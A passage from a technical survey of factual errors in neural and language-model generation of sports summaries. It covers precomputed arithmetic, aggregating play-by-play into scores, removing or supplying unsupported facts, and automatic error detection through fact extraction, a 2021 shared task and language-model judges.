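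A calculated number can also match an unrelated cell by chance, as the "five" in "five starters" matched Vučević's free throws. Detroit scored 52 points in the first half, and Orlando's shooting percentage, 51.9%, also rounds to 52. If a reporter wrote that the Pistons led the Magic 52–49 at the half, training could reward the 2017 model for copying the 52 from Orlando's shooting percentage.

Some neural systems did use derived terms correctly. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the Document-Level Generation and Translation Task* (2019) lists double-doubles among the facts that its model got right although they were not in the input, and prints a correct sentence about Kevin Love's 29 points and 13 rebounds. The same model made up league positions and season averages. The early networks had evidently learned something about double-doubles, but it is unclear how much, because a single example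 gives no error rate and Thomson and Reiter did not count the correct uses alongside the 23 errors.

Language models from 2024 made similar mistakes. Sundararajan and colleagues print extracts about an overtime game between the Lakers and the Hawks. Llama-3.1-70B wrote that the Lakers tied the game at 130–129, when the score was 123–123. It also credited LeBron James and Anthony Davis with a combined 63 points instead of 77, although the prompt included an instruction not to calculate players' totals. Qwen2.5-72B gave James a double-double when he had a triple-double.

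### Calculating before the model writes

Before language models, the most direct remedy was to calculate the numbers in advance and have the network select from the results. Nie and colleagues used two operations. Subtraction gives the difference between two values in a column, such as the two teams' points. Argmax returns the row with the highest value in a column, such as the top scorer.

A difference of 14 points is not enough by itself for the network to choose a verb. Nie and colleagues therefore added a small layer that sorts differences into five overlapping bins, each with its own learned vector, so that similar margins lead to similar words. The trained model used "edge" and "hold off" only for narrow wins, and "rout" and "blow out" only for wins by ten or more points.

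The decoder has separate attention over the table and over the calculated results, which produce the vectors $\mathbf{c}^{ctx}_t$ and $\mathbf{c}^{op}_t$. A gate $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance for each word:

$$\mathbf{c}_t = (1 - \lambda_t)\,\mathbf{c}^{op}_t + \lambda_t\,\mathbf{c}^{ctx}_t$$

For the Atlanta Hawks' 114–111 win over the Nets, an ordinary copy model wrote the headline "nets rally from 17 down to top nets 111-111". The new model named the right winner and score when subtraction was its only operation. When argmax was added, it also named the Hawks' top scorer, Al Horford, and gave his 24 points.

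Three raters then checked three random RotoWire sentences from each of 15 games. The table gives the average number of facts that the data contradicted, with their share of all facts of that kind in brackets.

| | Facts stated in the table | Facts derived from it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy model | 3.75 (21%) | 0.89 (29%) |
| Results added as extra records | 5.55 (23%) | 0.42 (14%) |
| Separate attention, bins and gate | 2.24 (12%) | 0.18 (6%) |

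The copy model got derived facts wrong more often than stated ones, but derived facts were so rare that they accounted for only about a fifth of these errors. Adding the calculated results as ordinary records halved the errors in derived facts but slightly raised the error rate for stated ones, possibly because the network had more records to choose from. The full model reduced both kinds of error.

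The method does not scale easily. A table with 24 players and 20 columns of numbers has 5,520 pairs of values in the same column, almost nine times the number of records in an average RotoWire game, and hardly any of the differences are worth mentioning. Nie and colleagues suggest keeping only combinations that reporters had mentioned in the training data. Their two operations also do not cover half-time scores, which need addition, or double-doubles, which need counting.

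A system can also calculate the numbers after it generates the text. Nie and colleagues mention a 2017 system by Murakami and colleagues for stock-market comments, in which a network generated the text and defined arithmetic operations then supplied the prices.

### Adding up points from play-by-play

Basketball Reference's *Orlando Magic at Detroit Pistons Play-By-Play, November 17, 2014* prints the running score beside each play, so a writer can copy a team's total at any moment. Early in the game, for example, it shows Detroit ahead 5–2 after a three-pointer by Jennings and layups by Fournier and Greg Monroe. Without the running score, the writer would have to add up every basket.

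Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *When Reasoning Meets Information Aggregation*, tested six language models on that task. Each model read the descriptions of the plays in one quarter and had to give both teams' points. This required identifying each scoring play, its point value and the team that scored, then adding up the points. A quarter has about 116 plays, about 29 of which score points.

The researchers also tried dividing the work. In one version, the model scored small batches of plays and a program added the results. In another, the model gave each player's points and a program added them up by team. The table shows how often three of the models got a team's total exactly right.

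| | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole quarter | 45.5% | 67.2% | 17.5% |
| Batches of 30 plays | 84.9% | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| Batches of 10 plays | 88.6% | 84.2% | 80.5% |
| One play at a time | 72.8% | 60.6% | 22.4% |
| By player | 68.2% | 61.4% | 21.3% |

When GPT-4o read the whole quarter, most of its mistakes were small. It scored 86.7% on a second measure, which deducts a tenth of the credit for each point of error. It therefore missed by an average of 1.3 points, counting misses of more than ten points as ten. In a close quarter, an error of one basket can still reverse which team out-scored the other.

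Scoring plays one at a time worked less well than scoring them in batches of ten. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the instructions, which often overshadowed a single short play, so that some models, especially a small Llama model, made up scores. Another reason may be that smaller batches give a model more chances to make a mistake. If errors are independent and never cancel out, GPT-4o's 88.6% with batches of ten implies that it scored each batch correctly about 99.0% of the time, and its 72.8% with single plays implies about 99.7% for each play. The overall result was still worse with single plays because GPT-4o had to score all 116 correctly.

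Batches may have improved accuracy because the model reads less text at a time or because a program does the final addition, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. Hu and colleagues also tested artificial game logs, which they generated from a statistical model of play, with more varied wording. On these logs, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 37.9% with the whole quarter to 28.3% with batches of ten, and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 54.6% to 31.7%. Even when a program adds the batch scores correctly, the total can be wrong if the model has misread the plays.

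The researchers also varied how often teams scored in the artificial logs. Both Llama models they tested did worse as the share of scoring plays rose, and the decline was steeper than when the logs became longer. For this task, the number of values to add seems to matter more than the amount of text around them.

### Building score tables from commentary

A box score is the result of many such additions. In *Moneyball with LLMs*, Upadhyay, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) asked models to build one from commentary. The basketball task covered 998 games and required ten statistics for each of about 24 players. In the cricket task, models received descriptions of every ball in an innings and had to produce one table for the batsmen and one for the bowlers.

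Models filling in tables from cricket commentary were much more accurate when they could copy the numbers than when they had to calculate them. When a batsman is out, the commentator often adds a summary such as "5 (9b 0x4 0x6)", meaning five runs from nine balls, with no fours or sixes. GPT-4.1 filled in 89% of the batting cells correctly when the text included these summaries, but only 61% when it had to count ball by ball. Accuracy fell from 86% to 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 85% to 39% for Llama 3.3 70B.

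The researchers therefore removed the summaries and compared several ways of dividing the work:

- The model reasons step by step through the whole commentary and writes the table.
- The model makes a table for each of eight parts of the commentary, and a program merges them.
- The model reads the whole commentary once for each player and writes only that player's row.
- The model turns every event into a triple, such as (Tamim, runs, 4), and a program adds up the triples.

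The next table gives the percentage of cells that were exactly right.

| | Basketball: Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cricket batting: Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole table at once | 30 | 47 | 62 | 39 | 53 | 52 |
| Eight parts, merged by program | 58 | 58 | 74 | 48 | 52 | 86 |
| One player at a time | 62 | 67 | 72 | 41 | 55 | 89 |
| Events added by program | 57 | 68 | 75 | 56 | 64 | 94 |

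Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that keeping track of many players is a bigger problem for these models than arithmetic. The basketball results support this, because when the model took one player at a time and did all the adding itself, it was about as accurate as when a program did the adding. The cricket results support it less well. Llama gained only two points from taking one batsman at a time but 17 from having a program add up the events, so adding was evidently a large part of its difficulty.

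Even with a program, no model got more than 75% of the basketball cells right. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable because the commentary does not contain enough information to reconstruct every statistic in the official box score.

The errors also followed patterns that have little to do with addition. In cricket, GPT-4.1 tended to leave events out, so its totals were too low. When the researchers replaced basketball players' names with labels such as "Player9", Gemini's accuracy fell from 62% to 35% and GPT-4.1's from 47% to 29%, although the sums were the same. Rewording the cricket commentary so that it no longer put the bowler before the batsman made models confuse the two roles. In one innings, the bowling table then included eight of the batsmen.

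### Calculation in the model or by a program

A program adds and compares numbers without mistakes, and a developer can inspect its steps. A language model can work from free text and does not need a list of operations in advance, but it makes more errors as the number of values increases. When the input is already a table, there is little reason to leave the arithmetic to the model. If the input is commentary or a plain-text log, a model must first extract the values, and errors in that extraction can make the program's results wrong.

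In its cricket triples, Llama 3.3 was supposed to write a 1 for every ball a batsman faced, but it often wrote a running count of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The program was designed to add these numbers up, so a batsman who had faced 16 balls would get a total of 136. Models also sometimes repeated the same triple hundreds of times. Nearly half of Llama's outputs failed on the first attempt, compared with about 2.6% of GPT-4.1's, and Llama needed up to 15 rounds to cover the whole dataset.

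A correct program with correct data can still calculate the wrong quantity. The Orlando–Detroit game offers several ways to do this:

- Adding the first two numbers in a row is right for quarter scores but wrong for running scores. With the Fox Sports row, it gives Orlando 28 + 49 = 77 points at half-time.
- A search for Detroit's top scorer that covers only the starters returns Jennings, with 18 points. Butler scored 20 as a substitute.
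- A test for "at least two" categories instead of "exactly two" finds the right players in this game, but it would also call a triple-double a double-double.

None of these mistakes produces an error message, and each result looks plausible in a sentence.

Finding a maximum also requires a complete list. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) prints part of the record of an AI agent that searched the web for the highest score by any NBA team over three days in January 2026. One search result listed a 150–95 win for the Charlotte Hornets. In the printed part of its next step, the agent picked out the Chicago Bulls' 125 points as a high score and planned another search. This wasn't its final answer, and it may have noticed the 150 later. But if it had given a program only the scores it had picked out, the program would have returned the wrong team.

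The model can also misuse a correct result. A program might calculate a difference of zero for the first quarter, and the model might still write that one team "out-scored" the other. Tree-of-Text used Python for its table operations but still gave the wrong number of rallies for a badminton winner.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones probably add up a quarter's baskets more reliably, especially if they reason at length before answering. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Upadhyay and colleagues let a model write and run its own code, so their results do not show how often a model would request the wrong calculation.

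For box scores, developers can avoid many such requests because reporters use the same few calculations in almost every game. A program could calculate the half-time score, the margin in each quarter, each team's leaders in five categories and the number of categories in which each player reached ten or more. That comes to about 40 values, far fewer than the thousands of possible differences, and each could have a clear label in the input. A phrase like "the only other" would still require a record of which players the text has mentioned. A program can produce that record too if a content plan fixes the order of the players before the model writes.

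## Statements for which the input holds no data

Many human reports end with a team's next opponent, which a program cannot calculate from the box score as it can a half-time score or a double-double. In the report on Orlando's win at Detroit, for example, the Magic go home to face the Los Angeles Clippers on Wednesday, and the Pistons stay at home to face the Phoenix Suns the same night.

The three older neural systems imitated these sentences without a fixture list. According to Thomson and Reiter, they "simply guessed team and day of week, and usually guessed wrong", which explains why Name errors rose so sharply at the end of their texts. A team's next opponent can be any of the other 29 NBA teams, including the one it just played, so a blind guess is right about once in 29 attempts, and reading the table more accurately would hardly improve those odds.

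### Why a network learns to guess

Wang (2019), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, blames such guesses on a mismatch between the human reports and the tables. The argument has three premises:

1. The human reports contain facts that are absent from the input.
2. Training rewards a network for reproducing those facts, just as it rewards facts from the table.
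3. The network therefore learns to make statements of that kind without support, filling in whatever details are likely.

The evidence for premise 1 is good. Wang estimates that the box score supports only about 60% of what RotoWire reports contain, close to the 61.2% that Nie and colleagues found by hand. Wang also sorted the unsupported sentences in 30 reports by type:

| What the sentence is about | Sentences | Share |
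|---|---|---|
| Earlier games, career highs and averages | 69 | 44% |
| The schedule, such as the next game | 33 | 21% |
| Events during the game, such as a late winning shot | 23 | 15% |
| Judgements, such as a player carrying the team | 23 | 15% |
| Combined statistics of several players | 9 | 6% |

That is about five of the 14 sentences in an average report. A program could work out some of them from the table, for example by adding up two players' points, but the table has no data for the first three types, which make up 80% of the total.

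Premise 2 follows from the training objective. The words around the opponent's name, such as "will" and "next", vary little from report to report, so a network lowers its training loss by learning to write them. Without a fixture list, it can do no better on the name itself than spread its probability over the 29 possible teams, which gives a loss of about ln 29, or 3.4. It can't avoid this loss by skipping the sentence, because the loss covers every word of the human report. When the trained network writes its own summary, it reaches the same point and has to output some team.

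The mismatch also occurs outside basketball. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) lists three other corpora whose texts mention an average of 0.62 to 0.84 people, places or things that are missing from the input.

### Removing the unsupported sentences

If networks produce unsupported statements because the reports they train on contain them, removing those sentences before training should help. Wang did this with a program that links each number in a report to a player or team and a type of statistic. For "Channing Frye furnished 12 points", it checks whether the table records 12 points for Frye. It groups consecutive sentences about the same player or team, and keeps the group if the table supports at least one number in it.

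In the Orlando–Detroit report, this rule would probably delete four of the 12 sentences: two about the next games, one about Detroit's recent defeats, and one about the team's general direction. It would probably fail to delete the sentence saying that Orlando had won three of its last four games, because that sentence is in the same block as the final score.

In an enlarged set of 7,500 reports, the average length fell from 334 words to 206. The deleted text contained hardly any table facts. The average number of matched records rose slightly, from 27.2 to 28.5, because Wang also added some calculated team statistics to the tables, such as half-time scores. Chiang and colleagues still used the resulting corpus, RotoWire-FG, in 2026.

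Wang then trained three existing models on the original and the cleaned RotoWire reports, with the other settings unchanged. The table gives their relation generation precision on the test games:

| | Original reports | Cleaned reports |
|---|---|---|
| Copy model (2017) | 74.8% | 79.9% |
| Planning model (2019) | 87.5% | 91.5% |
| Entity-memory model (2019) | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The share of wrong facts fell by 20%, 32% and 15%. These figures don't include guesses about the next game, because the extraction program detects only the kinds of fact that the table contains. The cleaning therefore also made the models better at reporting facts that were in the table. According to Wang, this is because numbers with no source in the table make it harder for the models to learn when and where to copy.

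There is less evidence on the guesses. Wang checked by hand the reports that two models wrote for 30 games. The models were the planning model and an improved version of it, both trained on RotoWire-FG. About 3% of their sentences had no support in the table, or roughly one sentence in every four reports. Wrong claims were three to four times as common. The low rate of unsupported sentences fits the argument, since the training reports no longer contained next-game sentences for the models to learn from. But Wang gives no matching count for models trained on the original reports, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

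Cleaning also had drawbacks. The entity-memory model's summaries became more uniform, mostly giving the score and then calling one team "the superior shooters". All three models wrote shorter texts, which lowered their scores on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the human report. The copy model's score fell from 14.2 to 8.7 even though its facts were more accurate, so a developer choosing by BLEU would have picked the less accurate version.

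### Supplying the missing facts

The opposite remedy is to keep the human reports and add the missing data to the network's input. Thomson and colleagues built the SportSett database partly for this purpose. It covers the NBA's regular seasons from 2014 to 2018, adds each stadium's name and location, and makes it easy to look up a team's previous and next games. They also recommend keeping whole seasons together when dividing the games into training and test data, because otherwise the "next game" in a training example could be a test game.

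Thomson, Zhao and Sripada (2020), in *Studying the Impact of Filling Information Gaps on the Output Quality*, tested whether the extra data helps. To find common statements that RotoWire's data could not support, they first replaced the names in the human reports with placeholders and counted the sentence patterns. The unsupported statements included opening sentences as well as closing ones, since reports usually begin with the day of the game, which RotoWire's tables also lack.

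The researchers then added three entries to the input of the 2020 hierarchical encoder, one for the current game and one for each team's next game. Each entry gave the month, weekday, stadium and teams, among other details. They trained the model from ten random starting points with the extra entries and from ten without.

Average precision rose from 0.70–0.71 to 0.75–0.77, depending on the rule for stopping training. Human reports scored 0.92. The researchers had extended the extraction program to check weekdays and next games, so wrong guesses about these lower the score. That may be one reason the encoder started at only 0.70, although it had scored 89.5% on the usual measure.

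Supplying the data helped, but about a quarter of the extracted facts were still wrong. The network still had to select the right record, now from a larger set. The paper doesn't break the errors down by sentence type, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors concerned the next game.

Schedules are an easy gap to fill because each team has only one next game. The version of SportSett in the benchmark collection *GEMv2* (2022) includes the next game in the input by default. Information about earlier games is much harder to supply, and statements about them are the largest group in Wang's count. One human report says that Al Horford had at least 20 points and 10 rebounds in three of his last five games. Calculating every statement of this form for runs of two to ten games, with six thresholds for points and three for rebounds, would produce 162 statements for each player and 3,888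 for 24 players, over six times the number of records in an average RotoWire game. A database also can't supply everything reporters know, such as a player's worries about an injury.

### Leaving the sentence out

Thomson and Reiter argue that a system cannot be expected to report facts it does not have, but should avoid sentences that need them. This is easy in a template system, where the developer can delete a line, as Wang did with the closing line of the 2017 templates.

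A filter on a neural system's output could delete any sentence that names a team other than the two that played. In Thomson and Reiter's 60 annotated texts, wrong team names and weekdays make up 290 of 1,214 errors. Some of these are in sentences the filter would keep, such as openings with the wrong weekday, so it would probably remove somewhat less than a quarter of all errors. It would miss most invented winning streaks, because those name no third team.

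Thomson, Zhao and Sripada object to Wang's cleaning because it removes some of the most common sentences in human reports. They see the task as doing what the human writer does, including telling the full narrative. A summary of the Orlando–Detroit game limited to the box score could not mention that Detroit had lost five of its last six games, which is arguably more interesting than Caron Butler's free throws.

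The objection is right about the value of background, but that value does not justify guessing. Readers learn nothing from a fixture that is wrong 28 times out of 29. The objection supports supplying the data where that is easy, as with schedules, and omitting the statement where it isn't. Cleaning the training reports is most useful for the kinds of statement that no available data could support.

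### Additions by prompted language models

Prompted language models don't learn the task from pairs of box scores and reports, so the mismatch in RotoWire can't explain what they add. But they were trained on a great deal of sports journalism and reproduce its conventions. They may also have memorized real facts. Given a 2014 game, a model might correctly name the next opponent from memory, which would still be unfaithful to the input. For a game played after its training ended, it would have to guess or look the fixture up.

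Sundararajan and colleagues tested two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Annotators found only about one Not checkable statement in every five summaries from each model. The older systems made several wrong guesses about teams and weekdays in each text.

Unsupported opinions, such as "relentless efforts" or a "classic match", were much more common. Llama's summaries averaged 1.3 each and Qwen's averaged 3.1. Annotators often disagreed about these opinions, so the counts are rough.

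Newer models also add unsupported statements, even when the input is very small. Priyanka and colleagues compared Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large Nvidia model, with T5-large, an older network that they trained for the task. Both described the same 110 sets of one to seven facts from WebNLG, a corpus whose human-written texts stay close to their inputs. Nemotron received three worked examples with each request and ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off. It added plausible but unsupported content to nine of the 110 texts and made no other kind of factual error. T5-large added such content to only three texts, but it garbled names or contradicted the input in others. Additions can be subtle, such as writing "official language" where the input lists only a language.

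T5-large made few additions, as one would expect from a network trained on well-matched pairs, but another result on the same corpus conflicts with that expectation. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, six experts checked 100 WebNLG items and found unsupported facts in 40% of the texts by BART, another older network trained for the task, compared with 5% for Llama 3.3 and none for the rule system written by language models. The two studies used different categories, and some of BART's unsupported facts may have been garbled versions of real ones. Still, good training pairs are evidently not enough to prevent a network from making things up.

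Song and colleagues tested this more directly on a modern model, Qwen3-32B. They trained one version on WebNLG and another on a corpus in which a program had matched the texts to the data, and which probably contains more mismatches. The second version was less faithful in most of the five domains. Training on WebNLG also cut the total errors in ice hockey summaries from 0.63 to 0.02 per text, although WebNLG contains no such summaries.

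The same training did not help a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its "Not checkable" statements rose from 0.53 to 0.70 per text, averaged over the five domains. They fell to 0.05 when the small model instead learned from texts that a larger model had written about the target data. This version's output also covered more of the input than that of the small model's other versions, so it had not simply learned to say less. The true error rates may be higher, because a language model counted the errors, and such judges missed 11 of 12 unsupported additions in Priyanka and colleagues' study.

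Developers can also forbid additions in the prompt. Kochelka and colleagues told their models to use only the given facts and not to "infer, assume, embellish, or generalize". This takes almost no effort, but models don't always follow such instructions. Llama, for example, calculated players' totals despite being told not to. Chiang and colleagues suggest letting the system search the web for player rankings and past matches, which their own method could not access. A search could also find the next opponent, although the model would have to copy it correctly from the results.

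## Detecting errors automatically

Checking one summary by the human protocol takes three people 20 to 30 minutes each, which is too slow to repeat every time a developer changes a model. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the check. Some programs give a text a single score, while others list its mistakes.

### Why word overlap does not measure truth

The cheapest check compares the generated text with a human report on the same game. BLEU, the best-known score of this kind, dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. If $p_n$ is the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the human text, then

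$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *c* is the length of the generated text and *r* is the length of the human one, so the first factor lowers the score of texts that are too short. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the human report says "Vučević scored 25 points and grabbed 14 rebounds". The table gives the scores of two possible sentences:

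| | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vučević scored 24 points and grabbed 14 rebounds" (false) | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 59 |
| "Vučević finished with 25 points and 14 rebounds" (true) | 6/8 | 3/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0 |

BLEU can score a false sentence much higher than a true one if the false sentence differs from the human-written one by a single word. Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, where a score of exactly zero is rare, but a wrong number still lowers the score no more than any other changed word. A true sentence about a fact the reporter left out also scores badly.

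Wiseman and colleagues found that the overlap score BLEU mainly rewards fluent writing, and Thomson and Reiter call such scores "not very meaningful" for judging accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues chose manual annotation over BLEU and ROUGE for their 2025 count of errors in basketball summaries.

BLEU can rise as a model becomes less faithful to its input. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) tested LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA described highlighted cells in 500 tables, with zero to ten example descriptions in the prompt. The researchers scored each text by BLEU and by entailment, in which a separate model estimates whether the table supports the text.

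| | BLEU | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 11.25 | 0.78 |
| One example | 21.54 | 0.63 |
| Five examples | 21.96 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned on 5,000 descriptions, one example | 24.15 | 0.36 |

The examples evidently taught the model to write more like the human descriptions, but the entailment score fell steadily. That score is also automatic, and it may be higher for texts that simply repeat the cells, as a model without examples might do. In a small human check with three examples in the prompt, people also judged fewer texts faithful after fine-tuning (8 of 30) than before it (14 of 30). The most common fault after fine-tuning was a wrong person, place or other entity, which appeared in 12 of the 30 texts.

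### Extracting facts and looking them up

Wiseman and colleagues' alternative to BLEU relies on the fact that a program can extract facts from a text much more easily than it can write one. Their method has three steps:

1. In each sentence, the program lists every pair of an entity and a value. "The Magic beat the Pistons 107–93" gives four pairs: each team with 107 and each team with 93.
2. A neural classifier predicts the type of each pair, or "none" if the two do not belong together. Here it should choose "points" for (Magic, 107) and (Pistons, 93), and "none" for the other two.
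3. The program looks up the resulting records in the table.

The classifier needs no hand-labelled examples. It trains on the human reports, taking as the correct type any type that the table gives for that entity and value. More than one type may fit, as with Tobias Harris's five rebounds and five steals, so the training loss adds up the probabilities of all the types that do:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{e,m} \log \sum_{t' \in t(e,m)} p(t' \mid e, m; \theta)$$

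Here *e* is the entity, *m* is the value, *t*(*e*, *m*) is the set of types that fit, and θ stands for the classifier's parameters. As with the copy mechanism of 2017, such ambiguity matters less over many games. The classifier was over 90% accurate on reports not used in training.

The extracted records give three scores. Suppose the program finds these records, in this order:

| Human report | Generated summary |
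|---|---|
| Magic, 107 points | Magic, 107 points |
| Pistons, 93 points | Pistons, 93 points |
| Vučević, 25 points | Harris, 24 points |
| Vučević, 14 rebounds | Vučević, 25 points |
| Harris, 24 points | Vučević, 13 rebounds |
| | Butler, 20 points |

- Relation generation compares the summary with the table. Five of its six records are correct, so its precision is 83%. The score also includes the number of correct records, here five.
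- Content selection compares the summary with the human report. Four of the summary's six records are also in the report, a precision of 67%, and they cover four of the report's five records, a recall of 80%.
- Content ordering counts the fewest edits that turn one list into the other, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a record, or swaps two neighbours. Three edits are enough here: insert Harris's points before Vučević's, then replace the last two records. Dividing by the length of the longer list gives a distance of 0.5. Papers usually subtract this from one, so that a higher score is better.

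Only relation generation measures whether the facts are right. Butler's 20 points are correct, but they lower the precision of content selection because the reporter did not mention them.

### What fact extraction misses

According to Thomson and Reiter, relation generation finds fewer than 40% of the Name and Number errors that human annotators find, and it can't detect the other categories. A very inaccurate text can therefore get a high precision score. The planning model of 2019 had a precision of 87.6% and the hierarchical encoder of 2020 had 89.5%, yet annotators found an average of 18.80 and 16.83 errors per summary, respectively. If the program extracts 25 facts from a summary, a precision of 89.5% means it counts only two or three of them as wrong.

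Much of the gap comes from facts that the table does not contain. The usual extraction program has no record type for the day of the week or the next opponent. Wrong weekdays and team names made up 290 of the 791 Name and Number errors in the 60 texts that Thomson and Reiter analysed. A program that missed all 290 could find at most 63% of the Name and Number errors. The method also works one sentence at a time, so it finds no pair in "He also had 13 rebounds", which contains a number but no name.

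Even so, the score ranks the three older systems in the same order as the human annotators. It is useful for detecting large differences between systems, but not for estimating how many errors a reader will encounter.

### The 2021 competition

To encourage better methods, Thomson and Reiter held a competition in 2021. They gave the teams 60 annotated summaries for training, 20 from each of the three older systems, and kept another 30, containing 622 errors, for testing. The teams had to list the first and last word of every error, along with its category. Four teams took part, using quite different methods.

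Eurecom, a French research institute, built a program that found the claims in a text, completed each one (adding the player's name to "18 points", for example) and checked it with a database query. The program covered only numbers and simple words such as "defeated".

The National Institute of Japanese Literature wrote rules for checking names and words, which differed for the beginning, middle and end of a summary. To check numbers, it trained a classifier to predict what each number measured and used another tool to work out who "he" referred to. Its rules also used the human-written report on the same game, which would not exist for a game that no reporter covered.

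Laval University's program highlighted likely errors by looking up names and numbers in the table and using a trained classifier for the other error categories. One person then annotated the text, using the highlights as a guide. The university also entered the program's highlights separately, without the human annotations.

The best automatic system came from Charles University in Prague and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. Kasner, Mille and Dušek (2021), in *Text-in-Context*, describe how it combines rules with a language model. For a sentence such as "Vučević led the Magic with 24 points", it works as follows:

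1. A rule-based generator turns the game data into many simple, true sentences, such as "Nikola Vučević scored 25 points" and "Tobias Harris scored 24 points".
2. The program selects the true sentences closest in meaning to the one it is checking.
3. A language model reads the selected sentences together with the summary's sentence and marks the words that are wrong, in this case "24".

After the first step, the language model only has to compare sentences with other sentences, rather than read a table. The rules can also include facts that need a calculation. Sixty texts are few for training, so the team also fine-tuned the model on synthetic examples.

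The results for the 30 test texts were:

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Laval, with a human annotator | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Charles and Pompeu Fabra | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Laval, program only | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Eurecom | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The test texts had about 21 errors each on average. The best automatic system found about 14 of these and wrongly marked four or five correct passages, a clear advance on relation generation. But false alarms would be a bigger problem with more accurate texts. If a summary had only one error and the number of false alarms stayed the same, fewer than one in seven of the marked passages would contain an error.

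The Laval hybrid did about as well as one careful annotator working alone, so the main benefit of the highlighting was speed. The three annotators in the original study had recalls of 0.82 to 0.87 and precisions of 0.92 to 0.98, although the researchers measured these on all 90 texts and after a further review.

The two leading entries differed most on the less common errors:

| | Hybrid: recall | Hybrid: precision | Best automatic: recall | Best automatic: precision |
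|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Number | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Word | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Context | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.00 | – |
| Not checkable | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.00 | – |

None of the automatic systems found any Context errors. The best one checked each sentence separately, so it could not detect that "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" followed a sentence about the other team. Laval's program marked half of the Not checkable statements, but with a precision of only 0.19. Recall for this category fell to 0.24 after the human annotator's work, so the annotator had evidently rejected some correct marks along with the false ones.

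### The 84 errors that every program missed

At least one automatic system found 538 of the 622 errors, or 86%, compared with 69% for the best system alone. The programs therefore had partly different strengths, although combining them would also have combined their false alarms. Thomson and Reiter sorted the other 84 errors by the kind of sentence:

| Kind of sentence | Errors missed |
|---|---|
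| Simple statement about a player or team | 27 |
| Comparison of the two teams | 26 |
| "The only other" player to do something | 14 |
| Statement that needs data from other games | 11 |
| Statement about a group of players, such as a duo | 6 |

More than half of these sentences involve a comparison, a group or the phrase "the only other", so checking them takes several operations on the table. Errors in plain numbers made up a third of all errors but only 8% of the missed ones. Word, Context and Not checkable errors made up 45% of the missed errors, compared with 30% of all errors.

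The 27 simple statements show that the programs also missed some ordinary mistakes. One summary credited Buddy Hield with "a season - high 29 points", an assist, a rebound and a steal, but those figures were Eric Gordon's.

Thomson and Reiter warned that the share of hard-to-detect errors could grow as generators stopped making the easy ones. A detector's recall on texts from 2021 may therefore overstate its recall on texts from a newer model.

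### Language models as annotators

Developers can now use a large language model as the annotator without training it for the task. They give the model the input data, the generated text and a definition of each error category, and ask it to list the wrong phrases with a category for each. A program then finds those phrases in the text.

Priyanka and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model and a GLM model as judges on a simpler version of this task. The models answered three questions about each text as a whole: whether it added unsupported content, altered a name or value, or contradicted the input. The texts were 110 descriptions that T5-large had generated, each from a small set of facts. Human annotators had found 14 of the descriptions unfaithful.

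| | Texts marked unfaithful | Correctly marked | Unfaithful texts missed | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 21 | 11 | 3 | 0.56 |
| GLM | 14 | 11 | 3 | 0.75 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It is more informative here than simple agreement, because a judge that accepted every text would still agree with the annotators on 96 of the 110. Both judges found the same number of unfaithful texts, but nearly half of DeepSeek's marks were false alarms.

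The human labels are not fully independent of the judges. One researcher annotated the texts. A second, who could see the judges' explanations, then reviewed every problem the first had found and every text that only a judge had marked, and made the final decisions. This could catch errors the first annotator had overlooked, but a persuasive explanation might also have swayed the reviewer.

The judges missed 11 of 12 unsupported additions, which can distort a comparison between generators. The Nemotron model's only errors were additions, so the judges caught at most one of its nine unfaithful texts. T5-large had 14 unfaithful texts by the human labels. A developer who relied on the judges would conclude that Nemotron made hardly any errors. Priyanka and colleagues therefore advise reading the judges' scores only as rates of contradictions and altered names or values.

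Such additions may be hard for these judges to catch because some of the additions are true. A language model may accept one because the fact appeared in its training data, but it has to judge faithfulness against the table alone.

For a more detailed evaluation, Song and colleagues had three researchers mark and categorize every error span in a text, so that they could compare human and language-model judgments for single texts, whole systems and each domain. These are separate tests because a judge might rank systems correctly but often misidentify the false phrases, as relation generation does.

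Conclusions that combine several facts remain hard to check. Onderková and Dušek write in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation* that trained metrics and language-model judges have limited reliability, especially for inferences.

### Checking a claim by running code

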